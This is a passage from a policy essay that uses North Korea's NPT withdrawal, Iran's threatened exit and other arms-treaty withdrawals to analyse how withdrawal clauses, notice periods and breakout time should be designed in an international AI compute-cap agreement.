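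Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, a legal note published two weeks after the announcement, concluded that North Korea had broken the notice requirement but doubted that this made the withdrawal void. Article X reads as a promise to give three months' notice rather than a condition of leaving. The withdrawal might therefore have taken effect at once, with North Korea owing reparation to any state that could show harm from the short notice. Or it might have taken effect three months later, whatever North Korea intended, though Kirgis thought that uncertain too. du Preez and Potter (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, dated the exit to the end of the three months, 10 April 2003.

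North Korea's reasons for withdrawing were also disputed. In its 1993 notice, it cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the IAEA's demand for a special inspection, which it said rested on intelligence that the United States had fabricated. The second reason is peculiar because it treats an attempt to enforce the treaty as the extraordinary event that justifies leaving it. According to Kirgis, North Korea complained in 2003 that the United States had threatened it with a blockade and singled it out for a pre-emptive nuclear attack. Bunn and Rhinelander write that North Korea apparently felt no need to give reasons that time, because it was only ending the suspension of its 1993 withdrawal. Both accounts can be right if North Korea made the complaints publicly but did not offer them as a new statement under Article X.

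But North Korea could not use the old notice to withdraw over American threats in 2002. That notice was based on an inspection demand and a military exercise from ten years earlier. Withdrawing over the 2002 threats required a new notice, given three months in advance.

Legal writers disagree about who could have judged North Korea's reasons for withdrawing. Kirgis thought that customary law might require a state to judge its supreme interests in good faith, but the NPT provides no way to test this. Bunn and Timerbaev argue that requiring a state to give its reasons implies that the other parties and the Security Council may judge whether those reasons are adequate.

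The treaty's drafting history gives some evidence of whether the Security Council can block a withdrawal. Brazil objected during the negotiations that involving the Council would limit the right to leave. The Soviet delegate, who had agreed the text with the Americans, replied that the treaty's effectiveness was bound to depend on the Council's powers, and the requirement to notify the Council stayed. Bunn, who had served on the American delegation, and Rhinelander infer that the Council may forbid a withdrawal. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, conclude from the same record that the Council can review and judge a state's grounds but cannot veto its withdrawal. The Soviet reply supports this narrower reading better, since it referred to the Council's existing powers and claimed no new one. In practice the difference is small, because the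 Council's powers under the UN Charter apply whether or not a state has left the treaty.

Nielsen and Simpson also found that the negotiators mostly pictured an innocent state withdrawing in response to another's conduct. West Germany and Italy worried about being bound forever if NATO dissolved. Egypt wanted withdrawal to depend on a breach by another state, or on one state supplying another with nuclear weapons. The negotiators seem to have given little thought to a state that left without such provocation.

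### Why nobody ruled on North Korea's status

According to the IAEA's chronology, neither the NPT's parties, nor its three depositary governments (Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), nor the Security Council issued an agreed statement on North Korea's withdrawal. The chronology therefore does not support Finke's claim that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. The IAEA could not settle the matter, because it is not a party to the NPT and has no authority to decide who is.

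The other parties also had little to gain from a ruling. If they accepted the withdrawal, they would concede that a state under investigation can leave on a day's notice. If they rejected it, the treaty would have a member that was openly making nuclear weapons, and North Korea might have walked out of its talks with its neighbours and the United States. At an NPT meeting in 2003, the chair kept North Korea's nameplate so that delegates did not have to decide whether the country was still a party. Seven years later, the International Peace Institute (2010) still listed North Korea's status as an open issue.

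North Korea's safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the country is a party to the NPT, so the dispute over its withdrawal leaves unclear whether inspectors have any right to return.

### What the Security Council did

The IAEA's Board again referred the case to the Security Council on 12 February 2003. The Council held consultations on 9 April, the day before a full three-month notice period would have run out, and expressed "concern". China again preferred negotiation and blocked anything stronger. The talks it hosted produced a joint statement in September 2005, in which North Korea agreed to abandon its nuclear programme in exchange for economic aid and security guarantees.

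The Security Council took binding measures only after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test. Resolution 1718, adopted five days later, imposed sanctions and ordered North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. It also demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal and return to the NPT. These two demands conflict, because North Korea could retract its withdrawal only if it was still a party, in which case it had no need to return. The Council seems to have made both demands to avoid deciding whether North Korea had left. It also ordered North Korea to act as the NPT requires of its parties, so from October 2006 the country's legal obligations depended little on whether it was still a member.

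North Korea shut down Yongbyon under IAEA supervision in July 2007, as part of a further deal. In September 2008 it had the agency remove its seals from the plutonium plant, and in April 2009 it ended all cooperation and the inspectors left. It tested a second weapon that year and four more by 2017.

In September 2009 the Security Council promised in Resolution 1887 to take up any notice of withdrawal from the NPT "without delay", including the state's reasons for leaving. It affirmed that a state that leaves remains responsible for its earlier violations. It also urged governments that export nuclear equipment to require that safeguards on it continue even if the buyer's agreement with the IAEA ends, and encouraged them to reserve a right to demand the equipment back. This is the closest the Council has come to fixing the treaty's withdrawal clause, but its promise to take up a notice does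 not commit it to any particular response.

### Proposals to make leaving harder

Governments and experts made stricter proposals in 2004 and 2005, several of them in working papers for NPT meetings. The table lists the main ones, as reported in Bunn and Rhinelander's two articles, with an estimate of what each would have changed in North Korea's case.

| Proposal | Rule | Likely effect on North Korea |
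|---|---|---|
| Germany (2004) | No right to withdraw while a state is, or allegedly is, in non-compliance | Clear bar in 2003; in March 1993 only an allegation existed |
| Germany (2004) | Equipment, technology and know-how gained through membership stay under safeguards for good | Small, because most of the programme was home-grown or older than its membership |
| France (2004) | A state that leaves may not use what it acquired as a member, and should return it | Small, for the same reason |
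| High-level panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General | A notice prompts immediate verification that the state has complied | A second demand for the inspections that it was already refusing |
| Experts convened by Stanford and Princeton | The Council declares in advance that leaving in order to make weapons threatens peace | Possibly large, but only if China had agreed beforehand |

The rules on equipment would hardly have applied to North Korea. The Soviet Union had begun helping it in the 1950s, long before it joined the NPT. Its plutonium came from a copy of a British reactor whose design was public, and the uranium probably came largely from its own mines. North Korea therefore didn't get its bomb in the way France and Germany had in mind, where a state obtains foreign technology by promising to use it peacefully and then leaves the treaty with it, though that danger is real.

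A ban on leaving while in non-compliance fits North Korea's case better but is hard to draft. If the ban requires a formal finding, a state can file its notice before the Board votes, as North Korea did in 1993. Germany's wording avoids this by also covering alleged non-compliance, but a hostile government could then keep another state in the treaty just by accusing it. A rule that suspended a pending notice for a few months while inspectors investigated would avoid both problems, if the state let them in.

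Bunn and Rhinelander also mention a milder option. As many parties as possible could declare that they would not use their right to withdraw, at least until the next review conference. This would need no amendment, but it would not affect states that declined to make the declaration.

Pierre Goldschmidt, who led the IAEA's safeguards work when North Korea left, published further proposals in 2020. He accepted that Article X made it impossible to deny states the right to withdraw, so he looked for measures that governments could adopt beforehand to dissuade them, including safeguards that would continue after a state left the treaty. Such safeguards have a precedent. Before countries began signing NPT safeguards agreements, the IAEA safeguarded individual facilities under separate agreements that did not depend on the treaty, and North Korea had signed one in 1977 for two research facilities.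 Christopher Ford, a former American official who describes Goldschmidt's proposals, remarks that the failure to deter withdrawal is not due to a lack of ideas.

### Did the exit clause make the difference?

One can read this history as a case against Article X. North Korea joined the treaty, came under suspicion and left when the pressure grew, and the clause gave it a way to leave that looked lawful. At least by North Korea's account, leaving also ended the agreement that gave inspectors their right of access. Bunn and Rhinelander feared in 2005 that other countries would follow if North Korea faced no serious consequences.

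The order of events counts heavily against this reading. North Korea was still a party to the NPT when it refused the special inspection, unloaded the reactor fuel and expelled the inspectors. Each of these steps did more to hide its programme than the withdrawal announcement of January 2003, and none of them depended on a right to leave. If the NPT had contained no exit clause, the IAEA would have had a clearer legal position, since nobody could have claimed that the safeguards agreement had lapsed. But the IAEA Board declared North Korea in further non-compliance in February 2003 anyway. The obstacle to acting on that finding was the lack of China's consent, which a ban on withdrawal would not have supplied.

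A notice of withdrawal is much more useful as a deadline that forces governments to respond than as a source of information. The 1993 notice gave three months' warning, which was long enough for the Board to make its finding, the Council to vote and American diplomats to obtain a suspension of the withdrawal. The 2003 notice gave only a day, but North Korea's first nuclear test was still three years and nine months away, and the Council did not use that time. Most of the real warning had come from inspectors in 1992, and North Korea's 2003 announcement included a denial that it meant to build a bomb.

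The right to leave the NPT gave North Korea something to bargain with. In 1994 it promised to stay in the treaty as part of a deal with the United States for two reactors. The United States would have had reason to offer concessions to stop a plutonium programme without safeguards even if the treaty had allowed no exit, so it is hard to say how much of what it offered was for membership. Still, a withdrawal notice that takes effect on a fixed date is a good way to get another government to negotiate, and North Korea won concessions for suspending its notice.

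The deal was worth making, because the freeze halted North Korea's plutonium programme for most of a decade. It did not stop uranium enrichment, which the United States says was going on for part of that time, and which can be done in buildings much less conspicuous than a reactor.

No state has followed North Korea out of the NPT in the 23 years since, although du Preez and Potter were already worried about further departures in April 2003. This is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about the exit clause, because few governments have had reason to use it. India, Pakistan and Israel, the states most determined to keep a nuclear option, never joined. Iraq pursued a weapon in secret while it was a member, and membership gave it access to civilian technology and a presumption of innocence. Most other parties have never wanted a bomb, or rely on an ally that has one. The record does show that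 a short notice period and a self-judged ground for leaving are not enough by themselves to cause a mass exit from a treaty.

### Iran's threats to leave

Iran may become the second state to withdraw from the NPT. The United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow in June 2025 and attacked the country again in 2026. On 28 March 2026 a member of parliament announced a fast-tracked bill to leave the NPT, although parliament had not met since the strikes began, according to Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026). The bill would also repeal the law that put the 2015 nuclear deal into effect. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reports that its sponsor quoted the supreme-interests wording of Article X, and that supporters cited attacks on sites that had been under IAEA safeguards.

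In September the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes for failing to meet its safeguards obligations, with Russia, China and Niger against. Iranian lawmakers submitted another bill to leave the NPT soon afterwards, according to *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* in Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Hezbollah, Iran's Lebanese ally. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, also said in September that Iran still did not intend to build nuclear weapons, but could still leave the treaty in response to threats.

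By October a lawmaker had counted ten such bills. None can take Iran out of the treaty without the leadership's agreement. According to Vesti.bg's Bulgarian news report *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО*, the head of parliament's national security committee, Ebrahim Azizi, said on 23 November that members were ready to pass a bill urgently once the state decided to leave. As of early December 2026 Iran was still a party.

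Iran would have a better case for withdrawing under the text of Article X than North Korea had. Air strikes on safeguarded nuclear sites are extraordinary and clearly relate to the subject of the treaty. Yet Iran would also be leaving just after a referral for non-compliance, which Germany wanted to prohibit in 2004. A strict version of that rule would hold Iran to the treaty without addressing the complaint that membership had failed to protect its facilities.

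Iran's restraint so far probably has more to do with strategy than with law. Melnikova (2026) reports in the Russian newspaper Izvestia (*Скорого выхода Ирана из ДНЯО ожидать не следует. И вот почему*) that neither Russia nor China supports an Iranian exit, and judges an early one unlikely. The former Iranian diplomat Hossein Mousavian, whose argument appears in Tabnak's *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم/ خطر جنگ دوباره جدی است*, warns that leaving to build a weapon could expose Iran to attack before it had a deterrent. Giving three months' notice would warn such a government's enemies of its plans. This helps to explain why North Korea wanted to give only one day's notice, and suggests that a longer notice period could make some governments less willing to leave openly.

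Like North Korea in December 2002, Iran has stopped the most important inspections while still a party to the NPT. *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a Jewish Press editorial hostile to Tehran, says that the IAEA has had no access to the key sites since June 2025 and cannot establish what became of Iran's highly enriched uranium. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation has said that the agency cannot demand access to the bombed sites until it condemns the attacks.

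### What carries over to AI

The drafting lessons apply almost unchanged to an AI treaty. The treaty can state that a suspended withdrawal notice lapses and that a state must give a new one to leave later. It can make the full notice period a condition of leaving, which would remove the doubt that Kirgis raised. It can also name the body that decides whether a state is still a party and keep inspection rights in force after membership ends. Each provision takes a sentence or two, and North Korea exploited the absence of at least three of them.

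It is less clear whether other governments would see a withdrawal from an AI agreement coming. North Korea needed a reactor and a separation plant to make plutonium, and the plant's waste revealed that work. AI has a partial equivalent in the chip clusters that Scher and colleagues want to monitor, which governments can trace through the supply chain and their electricity use. But a training run leaves nothing like plutonium waste for an inspector to sample years later, and a team improving algorithms on a few machines leaves even less evidence. That work resembles North Korea's uranium programme, which continued out of sight while the IAEA was monitoring the reactors.

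The difference in speed is larger. North Korea's breakout time, the time it needed to obtain a weapon once it stopped complying, was almost four years, counting from its expulsion of the inspectors to its first test. That left years for diplomacy. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, smaller than the largest now in operation, could run at half its peak speed and pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in under six hours, and reach a hundred times that limit in about 23 days. If a state left an AI treaty with its data centres intact, three months' notice would help only if other governments acted before it ran out.

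Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, based on construction times. The fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the shortest schedule for a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. Finke wants members to be able to leave before a country outside the agreement catches up with them. That concern is sensible, but it conflicts with the purpose of notice in 1993, which was to benefit everyone except the departing state. A single notice period cannot serve both purposes well. It would be better to tie its length to what the departing state already has, with a longer wait for one that owns large clusters.

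Equipment is the only area where an AI treaty could have more leverage over a departing state than the NPT had. The French idea of taking back what a state acquired as a member would have taken very little from North Korea, but it could deprive a country that imports its AI chips of nearly all of them.

This hold weakens if the withdrawing state is one of the leaders in AI. North Korea was poor, isolated and dependent on foreign fuel and food, yet it avoided binding measures for 13 years after its first notice because one permanent member of the Security Council preferred to negotiate. The United States and China could each veto such measures themselves.

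## Does a right to leave weaken limits on an AI race?

A right to leave weakens limits on AI if it makes rivals expect each other to leave, but it strengthens those limits if it brings in states that would otherwise stay out or cheat. The net effect depends mostly on how much a state could do in the first weeks after leaving, and a state that kept its chips could do a great deal.

### Why exit could undermine the limits

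Suppose the United States and China agree to a compute cap. Each would rather both held back than both raced, but the worst outcome for either is to hold back alone. The cap removes that fear only while each government expects the other to stay. An exit clause lets either one lawfully resume training above the cap, at a time it chooses and after as much preparation as the rules allow. If the treaty limits only training, a government could spend years building data centres and buying chips, then give notice of withdrawal once everything was ready.

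A government that sees this risk will keep its own chips and researchers ready in case the rival leaves. The rival will struggle to tell this from preparation for an exit, because the same data centres serve both purposes. Each side's breakout time then gets shorter, which raises the gain from leaving first. This can happen even if neither government wants to leave.

Changes in relative strength make the problem worse. Meyer (2010) says in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* that scholars have neglected how states' expectations about shifting power affect the design of agreements. In AI the shift could be quick. Finke cites an estimate that American models have been about seven months ahead of Chinese ones on average. A compute cap limits the size of training runs while researchers keep improving their methods, so a lead that depends on having more chips may shrink.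 A government that expects to lose its lead has a reason to leave the agreement while it is still ahead, and its rival knows this.

*International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, a working paper on trade policy, models how the possibility of exit affects the terms of a treaty. Governments in the model are unsure what policies they will want at home later, which makes cooperation attractive but also means that one of them may renege. The possibility of exit lowers the best initial degree of cooperation, and full cooperation is never the best choice. But weakening an agreement until no government would want to leave is never the best choice either, so the best agreement in the model still carries some risk of exit.

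Unlike a trade agreement, a compute cap may not be useful once it is weakened. Slightly higher tariffs still allow most of the trade, but a cap high enough for somebody to build superintelligence under it would achieve very little of what Scher and colleagues want.

### Why some states would not join without it

Helfer describes exit clauses as insurance, because states join an agreement more readily if they can leave when it goes wrong. Koremenos and Nau predict that where each member is tempted to let the others carry the burden, a long notice period will attract members by protecting them from a sudden departure. Among the 86 agreements they studied, those with this enforcement problem were more likely to have long notice periods. Koremenos later argued that details like these stop states from using flexibility opportunistically, and that the stability of international law depends on them.

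Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, 2020) tested the prediction on 619 environmental agreements. They modelled which states signed which agreements between 2004 and 2014, controlling for subject, membership, enforcement and each state's earlier signatures. The odds that a state would sign were over ten times as high when an agreement required more than 12 months' notice of withdrawal as when it required exactly 12 months, or 7.6 times as high in a second version of the model.

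This is weaker support than it sounds. Only about 2 percent of the agreements, roughly a dozen, had such long notice periods. When Peacock and colleagues ran the model on the previous decade, 1994 to 2004, the effect was negative. They conclude that the effect changed over time, but with so few agreements, a few popular ones could produce either result.

The same model's estimates for shorter periods rest on many more agreements, since just over a quarter of the sample allowed exit on less than a year's notice. The odds of a state signing one of these were about a sixth of the odds for a 12-month agreement. For agreements with no stated notice period, the odds were a little over half those for a 12-month agreement. If this carried over to AI, Finke's proposed four-month notice period would make states less likely to sign. But the NPT requires only three months' notice and has about 190 members,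 so an arms control agreement with a short notice period can still attract wide membership.

Two other results matter more for an AI treaty. The odds of a state signing an agreement were about a seventh as high if it allowed sanctions for non-compliance, and states also tended to avoid agreements that gave more authority to an international body. The MIRI draft has both features. A generous exit clause might offset some of that reluctance, though the study did not test this. States also preferred notice periods that they had accepted in earlier agreements, so copying a familiar clause may gain some signatures.

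Another part of the argument is that states cheat if they cannot leave. Finke writes that a member is more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little of its sovereignty, and that this is especially dangerous when members cannot shut down each other's chips. A government that no longer believes AI is dangerous can stay, leave or train in secret. Removing the right to leave will push some governments to train in secret, which is worse for the other members than an open departure because they keep limiting their own training.

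An exit clause can prevent cheating by governments that feel trapped, but not by one that wants its rivals to stay bound. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF) let either party leave on six months' notice, yet in 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a cruise missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it. If the accusation was right, as NATO later agreed, Russia cheated although it was free to leave, and it benefited because the United States remained bound for another five years.

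### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that joining an AI agreement is worth 10 to a state if the agreement goes well, which has a probability of 0.7. If it goes badly and the state cannot leave, the state loses 40, perhaps because the cap still applies to it while an outsider pulls ahead. Staying out is worth 0. Without an exit clause, joining is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 on average, so the state stays out.

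With an exit clause, the state can abandon a bad agreement early, so it loses only 5. The value of joining becomes 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, so the state joins.

But its rival gets the same right. Let *q* be the probability that the rival leaves opportunistically, causing the state a loss of 20. The value of joining is now 5.5(1 − *q*) − 20*q*, which is positive only while *q* is below about 0.22. Above that, the exit clause no longer makes the agreement worth joining.

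The result depends on the state's confidence in the agreement. The last column of the table gives the highest *q* at which the state does better by joining an agreement with an exit clause than by staying out or joining one without an exit clause.

| Probability that the agreement goes well | Value without an exit clause | Value with one, if the rival never leaves | Highest acceptable *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
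| 0.7 | −5 | 5.5 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 7 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 8.5 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 7.5 | 9.25 | 0.06 |

Above a probability of 0.8, the state would join even if it could never leave. The exit clause then benefits it little and mainly adds the risk that its rival will leave. So exit clauses suit agreements that governments enter with doubts, and a government that became more confident over time should want to tighten them.

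These figures make agreements without an exit clause look better than they are, because they assume that a rival with no right to leave never defects. If such a rival would cheat with a probability of 0.1, with the same loss of 20, the acceptable *q* in the third row rises from 0.12 to 0.21.

A penalty for leaving should deter an opportunistic rival, but it also applies to a state that leaves for good reason, which limits its value. Huysmans and Crombez give payment of a penalty as one possible condition of exit, and the surrender of chips under the MIRI draft works partly as a penalty. Suppose a penalty raises the loss from leaving a bad agreement from 5 to 20. In the first row, the value of joining falls from 5.5 to 1, and joining is worthwhile only if *q* is below 0.05. The penalty would have to deter nearly all opportunistic exits to be worth including.

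*q* also covers the whole life of the agreement, which Scher and colleagues think could last decades. If each American presidential term brought a 10 percent chance of withdrawal, the chance over five terms would be 41 percent. To keep *q* under 0.22, the chance in each term would have to be below 5 percent. That limit is somewhat harsh, because the other state would have benefited for some years before the rival left.

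But 5 percent would be hard to achieve in American politics. According to *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments*, 73 percent of Republicans supported leaving the INF Treaty and 74 percent of Democrats opposed it. The parties were similarly split over the Paris climate agreement. A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to expect that American membership of an AI treaty could depend on the next election.

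### Notice periods and breakout time

A longer notice period can reduce the damage from a rival's departure. If it gave the other members enough time to cut the loss from an opportunistic exit from 20 to 8, the state in the first row of the table could tolerate a *q* of 0.41. But the notice periods in the two main proposals for AI differ by a factor of three, because they guard against opposite dangers.

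Finke proposes a four-month notice period for members who need to leave, matching the fastest build time so far. The proposal assumes that an outsider already has enough chips to train a model at the agreement's limit. Members who gave notice on the day the outsider started building would be free when it finished. If they first spent two months detecting the construction and arguing about it, they would be free two months after it finished. They could probably still keep up, because they would have chips and the outsider would need time to train.

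The figure rests on uncertain assumptions, as Finke partly acknowledges. Builders may get faster, and the argument assumes that members have no reliable way to prevent or predict an outsider's growth. Good monitoring of chip sales would give members earlier warning, and they could then cope with a longer notice period.

A 12-month period would serve Finke's purpose badly. An outsider that built a site in four months would finish eight months before any member could lawfully respond by training. Even a gigawatt site that took 12 months to build would be ready on the day members became free to train. Scher and colleagues can accept this because their members would stop an outsider, at first with sanctions and if necessary by force. They want the 12 months as time to disarm the state that is leaving.

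Disarming a withdrawing state makes its breakout time much longer. A disarmed state has to obtain chips, house them and train a model, while a state that has kept its data centres can go straight to training. The table starts from the 23-day training run on 100,000 H100 chips, which would reach a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit.

| What the state has when its obligations end | Time to finish the run |
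|---|---|
| The chips, installed and working | About 23 days |
| No chips, but a seller who can deliver at once, and a four-month build | Almost 5 months |
| The same, with a 12-month build | Almost 13 months |
| No chips and no seller | Years, if it has to make its own |

Keeping the chips therefore makes breakout at least six times as fast as having to replace them, even if someone is willing to supply replacements immediately. The last row is the case to aim for, but it requires chip-making countries to stay in the agreement and refuse to sell.

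A notice period gives the other members more time only if the departing state keeps complying until it ends. A state that complied through a year's notice with its data centres intact would finish the model a year and 23 days after its announcement, which is longer than many of the alternatives. But a government that has decided to leave can stop complying early, much as North Korea did when it gave one day's warning, and the other members would then have 23 days. If the chips were already gone, they would have months whether or not the state complied.

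The order of removal therefore matters as much as the length of notice. If a state had a year to give up its hardware and left the largest clusters until the last month, it would have a short breakout time for eleven months. A treaty could require the state to give up its largest clusters first, within weeks of the notice.

### What happened when states left arms treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Finke considers it similar to a compute cap, because it restricted future technology as well as existing weapons and each side gave up a possible advantage over the other. The treaty had no expiry date and included a supreme-interests clause that required six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended the following June. His stated reason was a threat from outside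 the treaty, as he said that it hindered protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks".

An arms race did not follow the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty at once. Russia called the decision a mistake, but in May 2002, during the notice period, it signed a new treaty with the United States to reduce deployed warheads. The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an earlier agreement on warheads that had never entered into force. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as a response to the withdrawal.

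Russia's slow reaction is poor evidence about AI. The United States did not place its first new interceptor in a silo in Alaska until July 2004, two years after it left the treaty, and a few dozen interceptors could not have stopped a full Russian attack. Russia could therefore delay its response in a way that a government could not if its rival left a compute cap with its data centres running.

The INF Treaty is a closer comparison. The United States gave notice in February 2019, and its withdrawal took effect on 2 August. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have prohibited. It could do this quickly because the Defense Department had begun research on such missiles in 2017. The treaty banned flight tests but permitted research, so a party could comply until its last day and still be nearly ready to test a banned missile. A cap on AI training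 that does not restrict data centres or small experiments would let a party prepare in the same way.

Deploying a missile takes much more than testing it, though. The United States first sent a launcher for missiles of this range abroad in April 2024, to the Philippines. If Russia had already broken the treaty, the US exit was not opportunistic in the sense of the worked example. American officials also complained that China, which was not a party, had built a large arsenal of these missiles.

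The most recent departures are from the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. Article 20 lets a party leave on six months' notice. The party must explain its reasons in full to the other parties and the Security Council, but does not have to claim that extraordinary events have occurred. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. They cited the threat from Russia, which has never joined the convention.

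Article 20 also provides that if a state is in an armed conflict when its six months run out, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict ends. Ukraine, at war since 2022, therefore could not leave the Ottawa Convention. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead, and several other parties objected that the convention does not allow this. Finke notes that the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has a similar rule on withdrawal during armed conflict.

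Copying the rule against leaving during a war into an AI treaty would probably be a mistake. The rule aims to stop a state from dropping its obligations just when they begin to matter, which has some appeal if the concern is a war over Taiwan. But a government fighting for its survival is unlikely to obey it, and inspectors could hardly stay in data centres that were being bombed. The rule also gives a state that fears war a reason to leave before the fighting starts. The five states that left in time were at peace, and Ukraine's position next door showed them the risk of waiting.

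The Paris climate agreement has an initial waiting period, which the AI drafts lack. No party could give notice of withdrawal during the first three years after the agreement entered into force, and a withdrawal then took effect 12 months after notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit did not take effect until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election. The country rejoined under President Biden 107 days later. The waiting period had expired by 2025, so the second American withdrawal required only the 12 months' notice.

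A similar waiting period would protect an AI treaty in its early years, when governments have the least experience of one another's compliance. It would also keep members in the treaty if an outsider began to catch up, which is Finke's main worry.

### Do other states follow?

A state's exit may do more damage if other states follow. Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), in *After Exit*, observes that some institutions decay after the United States leaves while others survive, and tries to explain the difference by whether other states can take the lead and how much authority the institution has. Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow*, argues that a series of withdrawals is unlikely because an American withdrawal mostly sways the leader's own supporters and leaves global public support largely intact.

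Five states bordering Russia left the Ottawa Convention within a few months of each other, but about 160 others stayed, so the withdrawals were clustered without becoming a cascade. The danger for AI is that the states in the most similar situations are also the ones an agreement most depends on. The Ottawa Convention can survive without Finland, and Europe and Japan could lead a climate agreement for four years. If the United States left a compute cap, no other member could take its place, and China would have little reason to remain bound.

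### What leaving costs a state later

Reputation might keep a state in an agreement even if the exit clause makes leaving easy. Finke relies heavily on reputation, and expects it to be the main reason to comply if members cannot control each other's chips. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) best measures how leaving affects a state's later cooperation.

Schmidt collected 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2010. In 572 cases, a state left a treaty while others remained. Because one exit makes others more likely, Schmidt studied only the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave.

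For each case, the study uses a method called difference-in-differences to compare the states that stayed in the treaty with similar states that had never joined it. It counts how many other treaties each state ratified each year, including only those the departing state already belonged to. If the departure made a difference, the two groups' counts should move in parallel beforehand and diverge afterwards. Schmidt also matched the groups on trade, power, democracy and their earlier cooperation with the departing state.

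Over the seven years after a state announced its withdrawal, the remaining members ratified 7.9 percent fewer treaties with it than the comparison suggests they otherwise would have. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that is about 29 fewer ratifications out of 368. The gap was 5.3 percent after one year and 9.8 percent after four. States outside the treaty did not change their behaviour.

That last result counts against the usual idea of reputation. A withdrawal is public, so if it proved that a state was unreliable, everyone should have become warier. Schmidt's explanation is that the remaining members had dealt with the state directly and were harmed by its withdrawal. The main example is France's withdrawal in 1966 from a NATO agreement on the status of forces. President Lyndon Johnson ordered American officials to avoid reprisals, but senior officials still pressed for concessions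 to punish France. Meanwhile, the Soviet ambassador in Paris said his country would gladly sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty.

The effect was larger when a major power left and when the treaty had more members. Departures from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation on unrelated subjects, much more than departures from environmental and human rights treaties did. An American or Chinese exit from a global AI agreement would have all the features linked to greater harm, because a major power would be leaving an economic and security treaty with many members.

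However, only 9 of the 222 exits were from security treaties, so that part of the evidence is mostly about economics. The data also exclude bilateral treaties, such as the ABM and INF treaties, and would exclude an AI agreement between only the United States and China. It is also hard to compare a loss of 8 percent in ratifications with the benefits a government might expect from superintelligence. A leader who thought that leaving would bring a decisive military lead would accept much greater diplomatic damage. The risk of such damage may deter a government that is only mildly dissatisfied, or one that wants to leave to please its voters, but it would be unwise to rely on it in a race.

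### Is the clause needed if there is no capable outsider?

Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Finke thinks it likely that every state able to host frontier development would end up joining, in which case members would have no right to leave. To plan for a worse case, Finke assumes that some capable states would stay outside.

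The recommendation rests on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, and on the disputes over withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. The Washington treaty is a strange choice because, as Finke's own appendix describes, any party could end it for everyone after about 14 years by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason. Japan, a founding member, gave notice in December 1934, and the limits ended two years later. Any success the treaty had is therefore evidence for a long initial commitment followed by an easy exit.

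Some recent withdrawals support Finke's view better. The United States left the ABM Treaty citing threats from countries outside it, and the five European states left the Ottawa Convention because of Russia, which had not joined it. If those outside countries had been members and had complied, the states that withdrew would not have had their main reason to leave.

But a member may also want to leave because another member is cheating, as the United States said Russia had under the INF Treaty. Even without an exit clause, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention would offer some protection. It lets one side end a two-party treaty if the other seriously breaches it. In a larger treaty, each of the other members may suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes the position of them all, and lawyers often give disarmament as the example. The injured state would have to show that the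 breach had happened, which is difficult with a secret training run, whereas a supreme-interests clause lets it act on its own judgement.

A government may also change its mind about how dangerous AI is. Finke expects assessments of AI to change faster than those in other areas of policy, and says states will therefore want a plausible way out. They would want one even if every country had joined. Finke's agreement would last only five years, so a dissatisfied member could wait for it to end. In a permanent agreement like the MIRI draft, the lack of an exit would be much harder to accept. The state in the worked example would join on those terms only if it were at least 80 percent confident in the agreement.

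Finally, an agreement that starts with no capable outsider could face one before Finke's five years are up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped AI development but did not enforce the halt globally, the next closest developer would catch up with them in perhaps a couple of years. If better methods cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year, a country with a ninth of the hardware needed at the start would have enough after two years. Without a withdrawal clause, the members could then lift the cap only if they all agreed.

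It would be better to make the right to leave depend on the danger that justifies it. The treaty could let a member give notice of withdrawal only after inspectors had reported that a non-member was assembling a cluster large enough to break the cap. An escape clause might be better still. *The Breakdown of International Treaties* (2025) recommends such clauses as a way to neutralise opposition to treaties. In this case, the clause could let members exceed the cap under inspection for as long as the outsider did, so that they kept pace with it without giving up their obligations to each other. A member could abuse this by supplying chips to a friendly outsider and then invoking the clause, so the treaty would have to deny it to any state that had helped to create the threat.

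## Should an AI agreement end on a fixed date?

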